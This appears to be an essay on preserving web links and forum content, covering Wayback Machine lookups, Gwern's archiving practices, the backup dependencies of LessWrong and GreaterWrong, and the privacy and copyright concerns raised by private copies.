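The Internet Archive runs a lookup service that takes a dead link's address and a date and returns the nearest snapshot. In one of Gwern's examples, the request gives the old address of a mailing-list message from September 2001 and the date `19900101` (1 January 1990). The reply includes the status code 200, the timestamp `20110726181638` and the address of a snapshot made on 26 July 2011. A short script can send the same request for every dead address on a list and put the snapshots' addresses into the site's files.

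A Wayback Machine request dated 1990 returns a page's oldest snapshot, because the archive has nothing from that year and returns the nearest snapshot it has. A request with no date returns the newest. The oldest is usually better for repairing dead links, because the page has had the least time to change.

The oldest snapshot isn't always the right one for a historian. It usually has the fewest comments, and it may predate a correction the citing author had seen. Someone repairing a citation in a 2016 paper could request a snapshot from 2016 first and try the oldest if that one is bad. A person should check the result, since a soft 404 returns status code 200, like a working page.

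Gwern treats a link to the Wayback Machine as a temporary fix and recommends also hosting a copy of the snapshot. When copying the Wayback Machine's snapshot of a defunct website called Climbing Mount Improbable, Gwern found that it loaded all its files from the original site's Amazon storage. The developer hadn't yet deleted the files, so Gwern could save them, but the snapshot would have stopped working as soon as the developer closed the account.

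### Lighter practices

People with fewer links can save pages one at a time by submitting them to the Wayback Machine or printing them to PDF. One reader of croissanthology's post about archiving uses the Internet Archive's browser extension and watches for pages marked with a zero, which seems to mean the Wayback Machine has no snapshot. Another was surprised to be the first to submit the post itself to the Wayback Machine.

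ArchiveBox saves pages to the user's own collection through a Chrome browser running in the background. The reader with the extension had put off using ArchiveBox because of the cost of storage. To copy whole sites, the same reader had switched from grab-site to Browsertrix because websites were harder to crawl in 2026 than in 2024.

croissanthology offers bloggers a script, written by Claude, that runs in the terminal of a Mac and is meant to back up the pages a blog links to. The post suggests that readers could also just ask Claude to set up a system for them. That could greatly reduce the 40 hours in the example above, and with it the number of links a site needs before copying pays. Someone would still have to check the copies.

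Saving links is easier to remember when it is part of writing. Gwern once wrote a wiki add-on that tried to archive every link on a page whenever somebody saved an edit. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) argues that archiving should be a normal part of website maintenance. Its author became interested in the subject after a former school in Tehran changed its website and much of the old record disappeared.

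Wikipedia's repair bots can only point a dead link to a snapshot that already exists, so other bots try to archive pages while the links to them still work. Gwern's first archiving program was one of these bots. The French company Linterweb set up its own archive of pages linked from the French Wikipedia after finding in 2008 that 5 percent of the links were already dead.

Authors can prepare for broken links themselves by using Robust Links, which Macgregor and Davidson describe. The author archives a page when citing it and adds the archived address to the link in a form that software can read. Readers can then open the live page or the copy. Gwern.net similarly adds a "live" link beside the link to its own copy. In a printed reference list, an author can get much of the benefit by giving both addresses and the title.

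In 2026 Wei Dai, a LessWrong user, released a browser script that downloads all of a user's posts and comments from LessWrong or the EA Forum and makes them searchable offline. According to *LessWrong/EAF Power Reader and User Archive (userscript)*, an earlier version broke when the site's structure changed. The new version keeps its copy in the browser's storage, so clearing that storage could delete it.

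### GreaterWrong and Issa Rice's reader

GreaterWrong displays LessWrong's posts and comments at another address. The user clone of saturn announced it in *An alternative way to browse LessWrong 2.0*, promising that readers would see every comment in a thread without clicking "load more". Bloom writes in *GreaterWrong Meta* that two LessWrong users maintain the site independently of LessWrong's staff.

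GreaterWrong gets its content from LessWrong's API, so if LessWrong's servers failed, it couldn't load new material or any old post that it hadn't stored. The two sites also share a user database, and some early readers were uneasy about typing their LessWrong passwords into somebody else's site.

GreaterWrong may have stored some posts. The installation instructions for its software, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *lw2-viewer*, mention a local database with a default file size of 16 GB but don't explain what it contains. The database may hold only recently requested pages, to make them load faster. No public test shows how much of GreaterWrong would work without LessWrong, so it can't be relied on as a backup. Its Arbital section is safer because it uses a copy that emmab downloaded.

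GreaterWrong may also be harder to archive than it was in 2020, when LessWrong's developers recommended saving its pages instead of their own. According to a programmer's note in *nab 0.11.0*, a tool that fetches web pages for AI models, GreaterWrong sends only the frame of a page to visitors without a browser, while LessWrong sends the article too. This could be a defence against bots. For now it is safest to save a post from both sites and check both copies.

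Issa Rice built another reader for LessWrong and the EA Forum. Rice's 2018 *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains that the reader makes each page by querying the forum's API, and that adding `format=queries` to a page's address displays the queries. The reader therefore seems to depend entirely on the forums' servers. Rice designed it mainly for personal use and for learning how the API works, and Vipul Naik paid for the tutorial and some of the work on the reader.

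Alternative frontends can depend on one another. *A soothing frontend for the Effective Altruism Forum* describes a site that gets its feed of new posts by checking GreaterWrong's version of the Forum every five minutes. Someone could find the same new post on all three sites and think it was well backed up, although two of them depend on the Forum itself.

The API has also made independent copies possible. A commenter on *Database dumps of the EA Forum* used the API to download every post and comment from both forums, and published the code. A more recent dataset of LessWrong posts and comments, *lesswrong_260509*, is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The number in its name is probably a date, 9 May 2026. Copies like these would survive the loss of LessWrong's servers, but they are hard to read as they stand, and images hosted elsewhere may be missing.

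Existing reader software could make a downloaded copy of LessWrong usable again. In a comment on Rice's tutorial, a programmer described Accordius, a program that imitates LessWrong's API so that GreaterWrong can run on top of it. Accordius was about 95 percent compatible with an early version of the API and ran on an old netbook. Someone with a full download could load it into a similar program and run GreaterWrong on top. People outside LessWrong already have versions of both the data and the software this would require.

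### Reliance on one host

A second copy helps most when it won't fail for the same reason as the first. If two copies each have a 10 percent chance of disappearing over twenty years, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 percent. If both copies depend on the same server, the chance of losing both is still close to 10 percent.

Gwern thinks people rely too heavily on the Internet Archive, which *Archiving URLs* calls "dangerously rickety" and "grossly underfunded", with few apparent backups. Gwern knows of one full mirror, supposedly set up in Egypt in the 2000s, but has heard nothing about it for a decade. This is an outsider's impression, and the Archive may have better backups than Gwern knows of.

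The Archive has also risked its money on projects unrelated to saving web pages. It spent years trying to set up a credit union. In March 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, it lifted its limits on how many people could borrow a scanned book at once. Publishers sued over its digital lending and won. Gwern, who stopped donating because of the episode, feared that the lawsuit could endanger the Wayback Machine, although the case was about books. Authors who pointed all their repaired links to the Wayback Machine would share that risk.

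Smaller archiving services are no safer. According to Gwern, Peeep.us, which saved pages on request, had closed by 2018. Pinboard's owner began neglecting it around 2017, and by 2022 the site often returned errors. Gwern had considered using Pinboard's archive but decided against it because the copies weren't good enough.

LessWrong also has a small team. In April 2026, the administrator RobertM warned users in *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* that the team often puts speed ahead of security and that the site isn't a safe place for secrets. The warning came a day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found many security flaws in software.

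One commenter asked whether LessWrong had air-gapped backups (copies kept offline) in case an attacker tried to destroy every record. Someone replied that there were many outside copies of the public posts but no known air-gapped copy of the private data. Gwern commented that air-gapped backups "should go without saying and already exist". It is therefore unclear whether LessWrong has them, at least for private material such as messages and drafts.

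Another commenter recommended that people with their own files buy about five drives. For each backup, they would check that the drive with the oldest copy still works, then overwrite that copy. Once a year or so, they would put one drive away permanently and replace it. An attacker who gets into the owner's computer can't delete files from a disconnected drive.

### Objections to private copying

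Most web pages are under copyright, and Gwern publishes copies without asking the owners. The essay reports only one formal takedown request, from a local newspaper. That suggests few owners mind, but it doesn't settle whether the copies are legal. Gwern keeps them out of search engines partly because some owners might object. Someone who mainly wants to protect their own references can avoid much of the risk by keeping each copy private and publishing it only if the original disappears.

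Automatic saving can expose private pages. Some websites protect a page only by giving it an address that outsiders are unlikely to guess. If a browser extension submits every page its user visits to a public archive, anyone can find those private pages there. The reader who uses the Internet Archive's extension learned this from experience and warned others against its automatic uploads. A filter can exclude known private sites, but it can't detect every secret address.

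Logins create a similar problem. Some pages can be saved only by a logged-in user. For example, the Internet Archive saved little except login pages from a Reddit forum about online drug markets, because Reddit had marked the forum as adults-only. But a copy made while logged in can include the user's name or text meant only for subscribers. Gwern's manual check can catch such details before a page goes online.

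Owners may also want a page to disappear. RobertM pointed out that LessWrong can't make mirrors and archives delete their copies of public posts. Under the same post, Gwern, who has spent years preserving web pages, proposed that LessWrong delete private messages after a year of inactivity and email people their own copies first. Another commenter didn't want to return after a year or two and find the messages gone. Public arguments and private messages need different rules, but a tool that saves everything treats them the same way.

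Gwern's copies are also less useful to other people because Gwern blocks search engines from indexing most of them, despite criticising the Internet Archive for keeping the Wayback Machine out of search engines. A reader who searches for the title of a dead post probably won't find Gwern's copy. Gwern also doesn't promise to maintain the copies' addresses, so a citation of one could break too. Documents that Gwern has deliberately republished, such as Bradbury's paper, are better to cite.

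A personal archive may not outlast its owner. Gwern recognises this danger and recommends putting copies in the Internet Archive, where other people already know how to retrieve them. But in hiding the local copies from search engines, Gwern also asks crawlers not to visit or archive them. If web archives comply, those copies exist only on Gwern's server and in Gwern's backups. Someone else would then need access to the server or a backup, and the time to put the files back online.
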